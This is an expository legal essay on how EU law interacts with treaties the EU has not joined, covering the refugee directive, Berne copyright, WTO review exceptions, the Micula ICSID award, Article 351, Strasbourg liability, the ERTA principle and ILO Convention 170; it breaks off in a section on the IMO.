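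Five years later the Court of Justice did test a directive against the convention, in the cases of three men convicted of serious crimes. The Czech authorities had revoked the refugee status of M, a Chechen serving nine years for repeated robbery and extortion. The Belgian authorities had refused status to an Ivorian convicted of raping a minor, and withdrawn it from a Congolese man convicted of homicide. The directive, adopted in 2011, lets states refuse or revoke status when a refugee endangers national security, or endangers the community after a conviction for a particularly serious crime. The convention lets a state expel such a refugee, even to a country where his life is at risk. But its list of people who are not refugees does not include him, and states may not make reservations to that list. Czech and Belgian judges asked whether the directive was therefore invalid.

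Germany cited *Qurbani* to argue that the court could not answer the Belgian questions. The European Parliament wanted the judges to test the directive only against the EU's founding treaties and Charter. France and the Netherlands replied that those texts require the EU to comply with the convention, and the court agreed. A directive that breaks the convention also breaks Article 78, so the court can examine its validity.

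The court then upheld the directive by interpreting it in line with the convention. The directive distinguishes being a refugee from having "refugee status", the formal recognition that brings a residence permit and other benefits. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment in Joined Cases C-391/16, C-77/17 and C-78/17* (2019), a person who loses that status but still has a well-founded fear of persecution remains a refugee, with the rights the convention attaches to being one. The directive promised such people rights "set out in or similar to" those in certain articles of the convention, and the court read "or" as cumulative, so a state could not offer only the similar rights. It also held that the Charter's absolute ban on sending anyone to face torture protects these refugees even where the convention would allow their expulsion.

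The two judgments are consistent on jurisdiction. The German judge asked what the convention meant for a prosecution under German law, while the Czech and Belgian judges were challenging an EU directive. But in *Qurbani* the court said it could not directly interpret Article 31 or "any other article" of the convention, and in 2019 it could not judge the directive without deciding what several articles required. Judges across the EU can therefore get a common reading of the convention only when an EU law is in dispute. Mr Qurbani could still rely on Article 31 before the German courts, though courts in other member states might interpret it differently.

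Article 78 is better for a claimant than substitution because it applies even though the members have kept some of their powers over asylum. In the 2019 judgment, the Court also did not examine whether the convention's nature allowed private people to rely on it, the condition on which the shipowners had failed under the law of the sea convention. A convention that the EU never joined can therefore be easier to use against a directive than one that it did join. If the ten governments in the silo example had written into their founding treaty that food-storage rules must accord with the fumigant ban, the silo owner could have the regulation struck down. The EU's founding treaties contain no such requirement for ship pollution or aviation.

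### Copyright rules imported through other treaties

The Berne Convention, first signed in 1886, requires each country to give foreign authors, in principle, the same copyright as its own authors. All the EU's members belong to it. The EU does not, but it has joined the WTO's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) and the 1996 Copyright Treaty of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which both require their parties to comply with Articles 1 to 21 of the Berne Convention. The EU therefore has this duty under its own law and also owes it to the other parties to those two agreements.

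One example is a dispute over a chair that the American designers Charles and Ray Eames created for a 1948 competition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Vitra, a Swiss furniture company, holds the rights in the chair, and in 2014 it found that Kwantum, a chain of shops in the Netherlands and Belgium, was selling a similar "Paris chair". Kwantum relied on Article 2(7) of the Berne Convention, an exception that exists because the parties never agreed on how to protect useful objects such as furniture. Under this exception, known as material reciprocity, a country need not give copyright to an object if the object's home country protects it only as a design. The Dutch courts disagreed about the chair, and the Dutch supreme court asked the Court of Justice whether a member state could still apply the exception.

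The court ruled in *Kwantum v Vitra* (2024), available in full in IPPT's collection of intellectual property rulings, that a member state could not apply material reciprocity. The EU's 2001 copyright directive protects any qualifying work for which someone seeks protection in the EU, wherever it comes from. Material reciprocity would restrict a property right that the Charter guarantees, so it needs a basis in law, and only the EU legislature can provide one in a field that EU law harmonises. The legislature had adopted reciprocity for the length of copyright and for artists' resale royalties, but not for the rights at issue here. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-227/23* (2024), summarises the result as a duty on member states to protect works of art whatever their origin or their author's nationality.

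The court also reasoned that the directive had to cover foreign works because the Berne Convention, which the EU must follow, guarantees foreign authors equal treatment. This supports covering foreign works in general, but it is a weak answer to Kwantum because the convention makes an exception to equal treatment for this kind of object. The argument from the directive and the Charter is stronger. As a result of the ruling, American designers may have copyright in Europe for objects that their own country protects only as designs, unless the EU legislature decides otherwise.

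One passage of the judgment resembles substitution. By adopting the directive, the court said, the EU had "taken the place of the Member States" within the directive's scope, and they could no longer implement the relevant parts of the Berne Convention. A partial transfer of powers like this had not been enough to bind the EU to the Chicago Convention on aviation. Here, though, two other agreements already bound the EU to the Berne rules, and the court needed the transfer only to decide who could use an option that the Berne Convention left open.

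Kwantum also argued that Article 351 protected Belgium's right to apply reciprocity, because the Berne Convention was older than the EU. The court answered that Article 351 protects a member that has a duty to outside states. The convention permits reciprocity but does not require it, and its Article 19 expressly allows a country to give greater protection. A member that has a choice under an old treaty must therefore choose the course that EU law allows.

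Vitra could enforce its copyright against a competitor, but the right came from the directive. It would be much harder for a company to have an EU law struck down for breaching the Berne Convention, because TRIPS is a WTO agreement and litigants generally cannot use WTO rules to challenge EU laws. *The direct effect (or lack thereof) of international law in the EU*, a 2025 survey by Gallo and Labus, lists similar rulings. In 2012 and 2020 the court held that private parties could not rely directly on provisions of the WIPO treaty on performers and recordings. In 2024 it ruled the same way on the Paris Convention, the counterpart to the Berne Convention that covers patents and trade marks.

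When an agreement refers to another treaty, private parties can rely on that treaty only to the extent that they can rely on the agreement itself. The airlines could use aviation standards to challenge the EU's carbon market because the Open Skies Agreement gives them rights directly. Gallo and Labus report that the EU increasingly includes clauses excluding direct effect in its agreements. Such a clause would probably also stop private parties from relying on outside standards the agreement imports.

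### EU laws that refer to a treaty

The EU legislature can also tie a single law to a treaty. The two exceptions for WTO rules come from judgments that predate the WTO. In *Fediol* (1989), a federation of European seed-oil producers complained that the Commission had refused to act against Argentina's trade practices. The Court of Justice agreed to review the Commission's decision against the GATT because the EU regulation on such complaints referred to the rules of international trade. In *Nakajima* (1991), a Japanese printer manufacturer could challenge the EU's rules on dumping, meaning exports at unfairly low prices, because the EU had adopted them to carry out a GATT code on dumping. Both challenges failed on the substance. At the time of *Fediol*, the EU was bound by the GATT only through substitution, so the case is a rare example of the Court testing an EU measure against a treaty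 that the EU had never joined.

The court has since narrowed the *Nakajima* exception. According to Stoyanov (2021), in *Three Decades of the Nakajima Doctrine in EU Law*, it was originally enough that the EU had meant to comply with trade law. Since Portugal's textile case of 1999, a claimant has had to show that the EU meant to implement a particular WTO obligation. Stoyanov finds one clear case of review and one arguable one:

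- In *Italy v Council* (1998) the court compared a regulation on rice imports with the GATT, because the regulation implemented agreements with Australia and Thailand. The EU had negotiated those agreements, as the GATT required, after Austria, Finland and Sweden joined and their import duties rose.
- In *Kloosterboer* (2001) it found that a Commission regulation on duties for poultry and eggs conflicted with a Council regulation that repeated a WTO rule on import prices. The judges did not mention *Nakajima*, and the Council regulation alone would have been enough.

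Failures are more common. When the EU changed its banana rules after losing a WTO dispute, it wrote in the new regulation that it should meet its international commitments under the WTO. The banana company Chiquita sued for its losses and argued that this statement showed an intention to implement the WTO ruling. The EU's lower court disagreed in 2005, calling the duty to comply with a ruling too general. Stoyanov thinks the statement was no vaguer than the one in the rice regulation, and it is hard to see why only the rice regulation should count.

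In *European Commission v Rusal Armenal ZAO* (2015), about duties on aluminium foil from Armenia, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further. The preamble to the EU's dumping regulation said that the WTO's rules should enter EU law "as far as possible". The judges held this general statement insufficient and found that the EU had created its own approach to imports from countries without a market economy. They repeated the point in a 2016 case brought by the shoe company Clarks. Winnard (2017) argues in *The End of the Line?* that this practically abolished the exception. Stoyanov replies that the judges only found no intention to implement the rule in question, and that the EU's lower court still stated the exception in 2019 when it ruled against a Chinese pipeline company. Stoyanov is right about the doctrine, but a claimant relying on the exception has little reason to expect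 success.

Both exceptions also seem to be confined to trade. The EU is a party to the Aarhus Convention, which gives the public rights in environmental decisions, but the Court of Justice refused to apply the exceptions to it. Gallo and Labus criticise this refusal, which the Court based on the unexplained claim that the exceptions are specific to WTO law. The shipowners' argument that a directive incorporating MARPOL should be open to review against MARPOL would therefore have faced the same obstacle even if MARPOL had bound the EU.

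Other EU laws give precedence to the member states' treaties. The EU's 2001 regulation on courts and judgments in cross-border disputes stated that it "shall not affect any conventions to which the Member States are parties" on particular subjects. One such convention, from 1956, covers international road haulage. The University of Aberdeen's *TNT Express Nederland BV v AXA Versicherung AG* summarises the leading case. TNT lost goods that it was carrying from the Netherlands to Germany for Siemens, and asked a Dutch court to rule that it owed no more than the convention's maximum. Siemens's insurer, AXA, then sued in Germany and won compensation. When AXA asked the Dutch courts to enforce the German judgments, TNT objected that the convention barred a second action while the first was pending.

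The Court of Justice held in 2010 that the convention's rules on courts and judgments applied only if they were highly predictable, helped the sound administration of justice, reduced the risk of parallel proceedings, and let judgments circulate within the EU at least as freely as the regulation did. The clause in the regulation contains none of these conditions. The Aberdeen summary objects that the court should have respected the clear wording. *The internal market and private international law regimes* (Cremona, 2014) criticizes the court more broadly for putting certain principles beyond the legislature's reach even where the legislature had chosen to leave room for an international regime.

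The court also said that it had no jurisdiction to interpret the haulage convention, so national judges had to decide whether its rules met the EU's conditions. German courts continued to read the convention as allowing a customer to sue even after the carrier had obtained a declaration elsewhere. The Court of Justice ruled out that reading in 2013, in effect limiting the meaning of a convention it had said it could not interpret. *German courts must now accept declaratory rulings*, a note from the transport insurer TT Club, describes the change.

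A clause of this kind lets a litigant rely on the treaty in a national court, but only as far as EU principles allow. It does not give a court grounds to strike down the EU law. A legislature that wants members' treaties to prevail unconditionally would have to say so expressly, and after *TNT Express* even that might not be enough.

### Treaties that supply the meaning of EU law

In January 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of WS, a Turkish woman who had sought protection in Bulgaria from domestic violence and a possible honour killing. To be a refugee, a person must fear persecution for one of a few reasons, such as membership of a particular social group. The EU directive on refugee status does not say whether women are such a group. According to *The CJEU says the Common European Asylum System must be interpreted consistently*, a note from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS),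 the court held that women as a whole may be one, and that victims of gender-based violence can qualify for refugee status if they meet the other conditions.

The court relied partly on two conventions on women's rights. The Istanbul Convention on violence against women has bound the EU since October 2023, although Bulgaria has not ratified it. Every member state has ratified the UN convention on discrimination against women, but the EU has not. The advocate general therefore thought that the directive need not be interpreted in light of the UN convention. The court disagreed because ratification by all the members made it one of the "relevant treaties" in Article 78(1), according to Strasbourg Observers (2024), a blog on human rights law. EU Law Analysis, another legal blog, notes that the court took the same approach in a later judgment.

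Ratification by all the members had not been enough to bind the EU to MARPOL. It counted in WS's case because Article 78 refers to other treaties as well as the Refugee Convention. Verfassungsblog (2024) points to a second link, a passage in the directive's preamble about members' treaty duties, particularly those prohibiting discrimination. WS needed only a favourable interpretation of the directive, and its wording was open enough to allow one. Since Article 78 requires asylum policy to accord with relevant treaties, the reasoning of the 2019 judgment suggests that the court could also test a directive's validity against the UN convention, though it has not had to decide that.

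The European Convention on Human Rights has a larger influence. All EU members are parties to it, but the EU is not. Article 6(3) of the Treaty on European Union makes the rights it guarantees general principles of EU law, which rank with primary law. Under Article 52(3) of the Charter, a Charter right that corresponds to a convention right has the same meaning and scope, though EU law may give more protection. The convention therefore helps to determine the content of rules that can invalidate a regulation, whereas in WS the women's convention was used only to interpret a directive.

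The Court of Justice nevertheless holds that the human rights convention is not formally part of EU law while the EU has not joined it. In 2015 a Dutch court asked whether a directive on detaining asylum seekers was compatible with the right to liberty. The Court of Justice answered in 2016 that it would assess the directive's validity solely against the Charter. It then checked that its reading of the Charter met the convention's standard, and upheld the directive. The convention's formal status therefore makes little practical difference to a claimant in an EU court, who can have a law annulled for breaching a Charter right that gives at least the protection the convention requires.

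The difference matters more outside the EU's courts. Article 6(2) of the Treaty on European Union requires the EU to join the European Convention on Human Rights, but in 2014 the Court of Justice found a draft accession agreement incompatible with the founding treaties. Until the EU joins, a person can sue the member states, but not the EU itself, at the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

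## The investment arbitration convention: member states caught between two duties

Under the investment arbitration convention, as under the human rights convention, member states can be held responsible for following EU law, but the EU cannot. If an EU institution orders a member to do what either convention forbids, the member must break one duty or the other. Romania has been in this position since 2014, when the European Commission ordered it not to pay compensation that an international tribunal had ordered it to pay to two Swedish investors.

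The tribunal sat under a convention concluded in Washington in 1965, known as the ICSID convention after the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, which administers the arbitrations. Under Article 53, a state must comply with an award against it and cannot appeal outside the convention's own procedures. Article 54 requires every party to enforce the financial part of an award as if it were a final judgment of its own courts, so an investor who wins can pursue the losing state's assets in any country that has joined. The EU has not joined, and substitution cannot bind it, if only because Poland, a member state, has not joined either.

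### An award of €178 million

In 1998 Romania introduced tax incentives to attract investment to its disadvantaged regions. Ioan and Viorel Micula, brothers with Swedish citizenship, invested in food production there and expected the incentives to last until 31 March 2009. Romania repealed the scheme on 22 February 2005 because it was preparing to join the EU, whose state aid rules restrict subsidies that distort competition. In July 2005 the brothers and three of their companies began arbitration under an investment treaty that Sweden and Romania had signed in 2002.

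Romania had been an EU member for almost seven years when the tribunal ruled on 11 December 2013. The tribunal found that Romania had breached the investors' legitimate expectations, not told them in time, and failed to treat their investments fairly. It awarded them 791.9 million lei, about €178 million. Interest has since increased the debt, and Cotidianul's *O nouă lovitură pentru România în disputa cu frații Micula*, a Romanian press report, puts it at more than $356 million in a 2019 US decision.

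Romania owed the compensation because it had abolished tax breaks to satisfy the EU. It carried out part of the award in early 2014. On 26 May the Commission ordered it to stop, and on 30 March 2015 the Commission decided that the compensation was itself unlawful state aid because, in its view, the money replaced the tax breaks. Romania had to withhold the rest and recover what it had already paid.

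### What Article 351 protects

In EU law, the first paragraph of Article 351 addresses conflicts of this kind. It provides that rights and obligations under agreements that members made with outside countries before 1 January 1958, or before joining if they joined later, "shall not be affected by the provisions of the Treaties". A member that honours such an agreement may therefore set aside a conflicting EU regulation, and even a rule of the founding treaties, but not the fundamental rights that the Court of Justice defended in *Kadi*.

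The clause protects less than its wording suggests, because the Court of Justice reads "rights" as the rights of outside countries and "obligations" as what the members owe them. It took this view in 1962, when Italy relied on an earlier tariff agreement to justify a customs duty on radio valves from other members. By joining the EU, Italy had given up any earlier right that conflicted with its new obligations to its partners. Outside countries kept their rights because, unlike Italy's partners, they had not agreed to the change.

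A member that invokes the clause must therefore show that the agreement predates its EU membership and that an outside country can demand performance in the case at hand. Von Papp's *Solving Conflicts with International Investment Treaty Law from an EU Law Perspective* calls this reading too restrictive. It argues that the drafters also wanted to protect the members' own interests, and that courts should focus on whether the two sets of rules really conflict.

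The Court of Justice clarified the EU's own role under Article 351 in *Burgoa* (1980). Irish authorities had prosecuted Juan Burgoa, the master of a Spanish fishing boat, for illegal fishing in Irish waters. Spain was not yet an EU member. Burgoa argued that the EU's restrictions on Spanish boats conflicted with a 1964 fisheries convention to which Ireland and Spain both belonged. The court said that Article 351 would not achieve its purpose unless the EU institutions also had a duty not to impede members in performing their older treaties. That duty only leaves the member free to perform. It does not bind the EU towards the outside country, and the conflicting EU law remains valid for everyone else. The article also gives private people no rights beyond those they already had under the older treaty. Burgoa lost because the EU and Spain had since developed new fishing relations, which the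 court treated as overlaying the 1964 arrangements.

Members must also work to end the conflict. The second paragraph of Article 351 requires them to take "any appropriate steps" to remove incompatibilities, and to help one another do so. In 2000 the Court of Justice ruled against Portugal because it had neither renegotiated nor denounced old shipping agreements with outside countries. In 2009 it ruled against Austria and Sweden over investment treaties that guaranteed foreign investors the free transfer of their money. The court found a conflict because the EU had the power to restrict such transfers in an emergency, even though it had not used that power against the countries concerned. Under the third paragraph, members must bear in mind that the advantages they grant one another belong to a common system, which discourages outside countries from claiming the same benefits under older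 treaties.

The protection therefore lasts only while the member looks for a lawful way out of the treaty, usually by amending it or giving notice to withdraw.

### The disagreement between London and Luxembourg

The Miculas sought enforcement in Belgium, France, Luxembourg, Sweden, Britain and the United States, and the Commission opposed them in all six countries. English courts at first put enforcement on hold while the EU proceedings continued. In June 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the Commission's decision because the Commission had applied state aid law to compensation for a period before Romania joined the EU. The Commission appealed. On 19 February 2020 the UK Supreme Court allowed enforcement without waiting for the outcome of the appeal. Britain had left the EU less than three weeks earlier, but EU law still applied there until the end of the year.

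Britain had been a party to the ICSID convention since 1967, six years before it joined the EU, so the date was not in dispute. The judges had to decide whether any country outside the EU had a right to have Britain enforce an award that Swedish investors had won against Romania. They held that every party to the convention had that right. The text makes no exceptions to the duty to enforce, and Article 64 lets any party take a dispute about the convention to the International Court of Justice. The scheme depends on every country taking part, because a country that refuses to enforce an award shifts the burden to the others.

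The Commission sued Britain over the judgment and won on 14 March 2024. In *European Commission v United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the investment treaty between Sweden and Romania had become a matter between two members when Romania joined the EU. The ICSID convention has many parties, but in the court's view it governs relations between pairs of states, much as a bilateral treaty does. The court said that other countries might have a "purely factual" interest in British enforcement, but not a right to it. It added that an exception to the primacy of EU law must be interpreted strictly, because otherwise most members could rely on the convention to move disputes about EU law from the EU's courts to arbitrators.

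The British reading fits the convention's text better. Article 54 obliges "each Contracting State" to recognise awards and does not distinguish between them by the investor's nationality. Much of the Court of Justice's reasoning concerned the damage to the EU's legal system, and that damage carries no weight with a country outside the EU. The court faulted the British judges for not examining in detail whether an outside country could hold Britain liable under Article 64, but its own answer was short and relied on its advocate general. Nobody argued the other side, because Britain twice declined to file a defence.

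But the Court of Justice objected more strongly to the procedure. The British judges had acknowledged a risk of conflicting decisions while the Commission's appeal was pending, and they were interpreting an EU provision on which the Court of Justice has final authority. As judges of a court of last resort, they had to refer the question to the Court of Justice. It said that they had "seriously compromised the EU legal order".

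By then the Court of Justice had already settled the question for courts in the remaining member states. On 25 January 2022 it set aside the General Court's ruling because the investors' entitlement arose from the award, which came after Romania joined the EU. On 21 September 2022, in a Belgian case, it held that the award had no effect and that members' courts must refuse to enforce it. This followed from the 2018 *Achmea* judgment, which found that arbitration clauses in investment treaties between members conflict with the founding treaties, since arbitrators may have to apply EU law but cannot refer questions to the Court of Justice. Aceris Law's *Enforcement of the Micula ICSID Award Rejected* (2022) reports that Luxembourg's Court of Cassation had rejected enforcement in July 2022.

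### Enforcement in 2026

The General Court heard the state aid case again and upheld the Commission's decision on 2 October 2024. According to Lexxion's *Compensation for Non-payment of State Aid Can Constitute State Aid*, compensation falls outside the state aid rules only if a public authority caused the damage unlawfully and the sum is unconnected to unpaid aid. The investors appealed in December 2024, and one of their grounds is Article 351.

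On 19 November 2026 Advocate General Athanasios Rantos advised the Court of Justice to annul the finding of state aid. As Sánchez de la Cruz (2026) explains in *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos*, Rantos distinguishes between giving a firm an economic advantage and repairing damage that a state caused by breaking its obligations. The opinion does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule. If they follow it, the Commission's ban on payment would fall and Romania might be free to pay the award, but the 2022 order would still prevent courts in the EU from enforcing it.

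American courts have not taken this view. In May 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the District Court's refusal to set aside the judgments enforcing the award (Penney, *US Court of Appeals upholds decision of the District Court*). On 14 April 2026 a judge in Washington ordered Romania to pay another $5.8 million for failing to supply evidence. Cotidianul puts the total sanctions at $21 million. On 24 November the investors asked for an order that would raise the total above $26 million, according to Simson (2026), in *Romania Owes $6M More Sanctions, Court Hears*.

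Spain is in a similar position on a larger scale. It has lost about thirty arbitrations over retroactive changes to its support for renewable energy. Sánchez de la Cruz puts the unpaid bill at €2.367 billion, including interest and costs. *Three jurisdictions, one message*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, reports that the Singapore High Court refused in February 2026 to let EU law override obligations under the ICSID convention. It also reports that the UK Supreme Court has held that Spain waived its immunity by joining the convention.

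Meanwhile, the Commission keeps acting against payments. On 29 July 2026 it opened an investigation into €42 million that another tribunal had ordered Romania to pay ten solar power investors, as Micheletti (2026) reported in *EU probes Romanian payout in green energy arbitration case*. In August it opened another into €32.95 million that Spain had paid to the Japanese firm JGC, according to OKDIARIO's *El abogado general del Tribunal de Justicia Europeo tumba la tesis*, whose sources include funds that hold claims against Spain.

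The payment to JGC raises a harder problem than the Micula award. Japan, which has never been an EU member, is a party to the ICSID convention and so plainly has a right to Spain's compliance. But Spain joined the EU in 1986 and the convention only in 1994, so Article 351 does not cover the convention. If the Commission orders Spain to recover the money, Spain will have no defence in EU law for refusing, and no defence against Japan if it obeys.

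### Treaties that members make after joining

Article 351 does not cover a treaty that a member makes after joining the EU. The member still owes its duties to the outside countries, but if the treaty and EU law cannot be interpreted consistently, EU law prevails inside the EU. This seems fair where EU rules already existed when the government signed, since it knew or should have known about them, but less fair where the EU acquired power over the subject only later.

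Von Papp reports that most commentators would apply Article 351 by analogy in that situation. The outside country had as little say over a later transfer of powers as it had over the founding of the EU, and the member broke no rule by signing. Some of them make an exception for transfers that the member could have foreseen. Other commentators reject the analogy.

There is a good fairness argument for the analogy, but the text is against it. The drafters chose two fixed dates, and members can protect later treaties themselves when they amend the founding treaties, because every member must agree to an amendment. The argument about amendments is weaker where the EU's power has grown through ordinary legislation under the ERTA principle, since a government can be outvoted in the Council. The proposed exception for foreseeable transfers would also be hard to apply, because almost any extension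 of EU powers could be called foreseeable.

In October 2022 the Court of Justice held that Article 351 covers only agreements from before 1958 or, for states that joined later, before accession. The United States had asked Germany to extradite a Serbian man who had already served a sentence in Slovenia for some of the same acts, and EU rules forbid a second prosecution. A Munich court asked whether Article 351 protected Germany's 1978 extradition treaty with the United States, which was older than the EU's powers in criminal justice. The 2024 judgment against Britain cites this ruling for its strict reading of the article.

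Members therefore need the EU legislature to protect their later treaties. It did so for investment treaties after 2009, when foreign direct investment became an exclusive EU competence. Saluzzo recounts that a 2012 regulation let members keep their existing investment treaties with non-EU countries if they notified the Commission of them and obtained its authorisation before amending them or making new ones. Without the regulation, members would have had over a thousand treaties in a field where they could no longer act alone.

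### The members' liability in Strasbourg

A court outside the EU treats the division of powers between the EU and its members as an internal arrangement. The European Court of Human Rights has examined the consequences for members most closely. In *Matthews v United Kingdom* (1999), Denise Matthews, who lived in Gibraltar, complained that she could not vote in the 1994 European Parliament elections. The 1976 act on those elections, which the member governments had agreed, limited the British electorate to the United Kingdom. Britain replied that it could not change the act on its own.

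The judges held that states may transfer powers to an international organisation but must still secure the rights in the human rights convention, and remain responsible for doing so. Britain had freely agreed to the 1976 act, which the Court of Justice could not review because it ranked as a treaty, so Britain was liable. Gibraltar's residents voted in the European elections of 2004.

The same court was more lenient in *Bosphorus v Ireland* (2005). Bosphorus, a Turkish charter company, had leased two aircraft from Yugoslavia's national airline. In 1993 Ireland impounded one of them at Dublin airport under an EU regulation that implemented UN sanctions against Yugoslavia. The Court of Justice confirmed that the regulation applied, so Ireland had no choice. The Strasbourg judges accepted that Ireland remained responsible for what its officials had done, but they presumed that a state respects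 the human rights convention when it merely carries out strict obligations to an organisation whose protection of fundamental rights is at least equivalent to the convention's. An applicant can rebut the presumption by showing that the protection was "manifestly deficient" in the particular case, but Bosphorus failed to do so and lost.

The presumption does not apply where EU law leaves the member state a choice. In 2011 the court held Belgium liable for sending an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, because the EU rules Belgium relied on also allowed it to examine his claim itself.

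The compromise in *Bosphorus* depends on its subject, human rights. The Strasbourg judges could defer to the EU because the Court of Justice enforces much the same rights. EU law gives a Japanese investor with an unpaid award no equivalent protection, and in the Commission's view it may forbid the payment. No rule requires a judge in Washington or Singapore to presume that a member state has honoured the ICSID convention because it followed EU law.

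### States that act through an organisation

In the Micula dispute, Romania itself withholds the money, so ordinary rules of state responsibility are enough to make it liable. Those rules leave a gap when the organisation acts through its own officials, because an organisation that is not a party to the treaty does not breach it, and the members can say that they did not act.

Article 61 of the International Law Commission's 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations makes a member state responsible if it takes advantage of the organisation's competence over a subject to circumvent one of its own obligations, by causing the organisation to commit an act that would have been a breach if the state had committed it. The rule applies whether or not the act is unlawful for the organisation, so it covers the case in which the EU is not bound and its members are.

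Suppose the ten governments in the silo example wanted to escape the fumigant ban and voted for a regulation under which the regional body's own inspectors apply the chemical. An outside country could invoke Article 61 against every government that voted for the regulation.

The rule is narrower than this example suggests. The International Law Commission's commentary says that "circumvent" implies an intention to avoid the obligation, so a state is not liable for an unintended result of its conduct. Intention is hard to prove in a legislature of 27 governments that usually have several reasons for a law. The member must also have caused the body's act. That would be hard to argue against Greece, Cyprus and Malta over the ship pollution directive, which they opposed, although all three would still be responsible for applying it to foreign ships. The rule would not cover the Micula dispute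 either, because the European Commission acted on its own authority and Romania did not cause it to intervene.

The 2011 articles are also not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them but did not adopt them as binding rules, and the commentary supports Article 61 mainly with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, including *Bosphorus*. An outside country would have a stronger claim against a member state that had itself applied the EU law, as member states usually do because national authorities carry out most of it.

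## Organisations that admit only states: how the EU acts through its members

Romania and Spain came into conflict with EU law because they had made promises to other states that EU law later stopped them from keeping. The EU tries to prevent such conflicts by controlling which treaties its members make and how they vote in international bodies. Some newer treaties, such as the Council of Europe's AI convention, let the EU join, but many older organisations admit only states. The EU has no vote in these organisations, even when they write rules on subjects that it regulates. It acts through its members, which keep their seats but give up some of their freedom to decide how to use them.

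### The ERTA principle

The main limit on members' treaty-making comes from a dispute about lorry drivers' hours. In January 1962 five of the EU's six members and several other European countries signed an agreement on the work of road transport crews, known as ERTA, or AETR in French. Too few countries ratified it, and talks on a revised version began in 1967. In March 1969 the EU adopted its own regulation on driving and rest periods. A year later the Council decided that the six members would finish the talks and join the agreement themselves, taking a common position. The Commission, which would have negotiated if the EU had been joining, asked the Court of Justice to annul that decision.

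The Council argued that the EU had only the powers its members had conferred on it, and that the founding treaty's article on transport provided for internal rules, not international agreements. The Commission replied that the EU's regulation conflicted with the agreement, since the regulation applied by territory and the agreement by nationality. It added that even if the two matched, the EU could later change its regulation only if every member also consented to change the agreement.

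The Court of Justice (1971) agreed with the Commission about who held the powers. Once the EU has laid down common rules, members "no longer have the right, acting individually or even collectively" to accept obligations towards non-member countries that affect those rules. The court inferred the EU's power to make treaties on drivers' hours from the regulation. It held that members had no parallel power, because separate action would endanger the unity of the common market and the uniform application of EU law.

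The judges also relied on the members' general duty to help the EU carry out its tasks and to avoid anything that could jeopardise its aims. This duty, known as sincere or loyal cooperation, is now in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union. It applies even in fields where members keep the power to make treaties.

The Council's position was reasonable. The court could have required members to respect EU rules in any treaty they signed without taking away their power to sign, and a government that signs a treaty identical to an EU regulation breaks no rule when it signs. The Commission's point about later changes is the better argument for the judgment. If the EU amends its regulation, a member still bound by the old text must break either the treaty or the new regulation. Spain would face a similar conflict if it had to recover the money it paid to its Japanese investor.

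The Commission still lost the case. The talks on drivers' hours had started when the members held the power to make the agreement, and telling the other countries midway about a new division of powers could have made the talks fail. The court therefore let the members conclude the agreement, because they were acting jointly "in the interest and on behalf of" the EU. The court devised this solution for a period of transition, but the EU later used it for organisations that would not admit the EU.

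The EU's exclusive powers can also affect treaties that members have already joined. The EU and Euratom, its nuclear counterpart, left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investment in energy, on 28 June 2025. According to HuffPost Greece's *Ελληνικές παραβάσεις του ενωσιακού δικαίου στο νέο πακέτο αποφάσεων της Κομισιόν*, the Commission sent Greece a warning letter in January 2026, telling it to leave as well. The Commission reasoned that trade and investment are exclusive EU powers, and that nobody had authorised the members to stay in the treaty without the EU. Even if Greece left, the treaty would protect existing investments there for another twenty years.

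### Labour: a convention that only states could ratify

The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, adopts conventions on working conditions. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the ILO's conference, and each delegate votes individually. Only member states can ratify the conventions, and the EU is an observer.

In June 1990 the ILO's conference adopted Convention 170 on safety in the use of chemicals at work. The Commission believed that the EU alone had the power to conclude it, because several directives already covered the subject. Most of the governments that took part in the case before the Court of Justice disagreed, and Germany added that the question was pointless because the EU could not ratify. In *Opinion 2/91* (1993), the Court declined to consider obstacles in the ILO's constitution. It went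 through the convention part by part, considering only how EU law divided the power between the EU and its member states.

For most workplace safety rules, both the EU directives and the convention set minimum standards, so they could not conflict. If the regional body in the silo example required workers handling fumigant to wear masks, and an ILO convention required masks and gloves, a member could comply with both by requiring masks and gloves. The members therefore kept the power to accept these parts of the convention.

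The Commission objected that it is sometimes hard to tell which of two rules protects workers better, so a member might avoid a rule that suited European conditions for fear of breaching the convention, which it could leave only once every ten years. The court replied that such difficulties could not give the EU exclusive power. That seems right in principle, but the Commission had identified a real problem. A limit on working time, for instance, may protect some workers and reduce the earnings of others, so one limit is not always more protective than another.

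The court reached a different result for the classification, packaging and labelling of dangerous chemicals. EU directives had harmonised these rules in increasing detail since 1967, partly to remove barriers to trade, and they set more than minimum standards. The convention did not contradict the directives and covered some products they left out. But EU rules already covered the area "to a large extent", so the members could no longer accept this part of the convention outside the EU institutions. The court did not require a full transfer of powers here, although it later did in the ship pollution case.

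The EU and its members therefore shared the power to conclude the convention. Since the EU could not ratify it, the EU could exercise its share of that power "through the medium of the Member States acting jointly". The EU and its members had to cooperate closely in submitting the convention to the competent authorities, ratifying it and carrying it out.

Only a member that ratifies an ILO convention is bound by it. Two documents from the ILO's secretariat and governing body, dated 1981 and 1989, concluded that members alone could be liable for a breach, even one caused by an EU measure they had voted against in the Council. The documents also suggested that the EU might ratify by making a statement on behalf of all its members. But some governments doubted that states could delegate ratification in this way, and the ILO had not approved the procedures that the Council devised.

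In January 2014, almost 21 years after the court's opinion, the Council authorised the members to ratify Convention 170 "in the interests of the European Union", according to the European Parliament's *International Labour Organisation (ILO) Convention of 1990 concerning Safety* (2014). Each government still decides whether to ratify, but it needs the Council's consent first for the parts that are the EU's responsibility.

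### Shipping: a proposal by one member

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, also admits only states as members. After the attacks of September 2001, it added security rules to its main convention on safety at sea and adopted a security code for ships and port facilities. The EU incorporated both into a regulation in 2004. Greece then suggested that the IMO's safety committee consider checklists or other tools to help governments monitor whether ships and ports complied.

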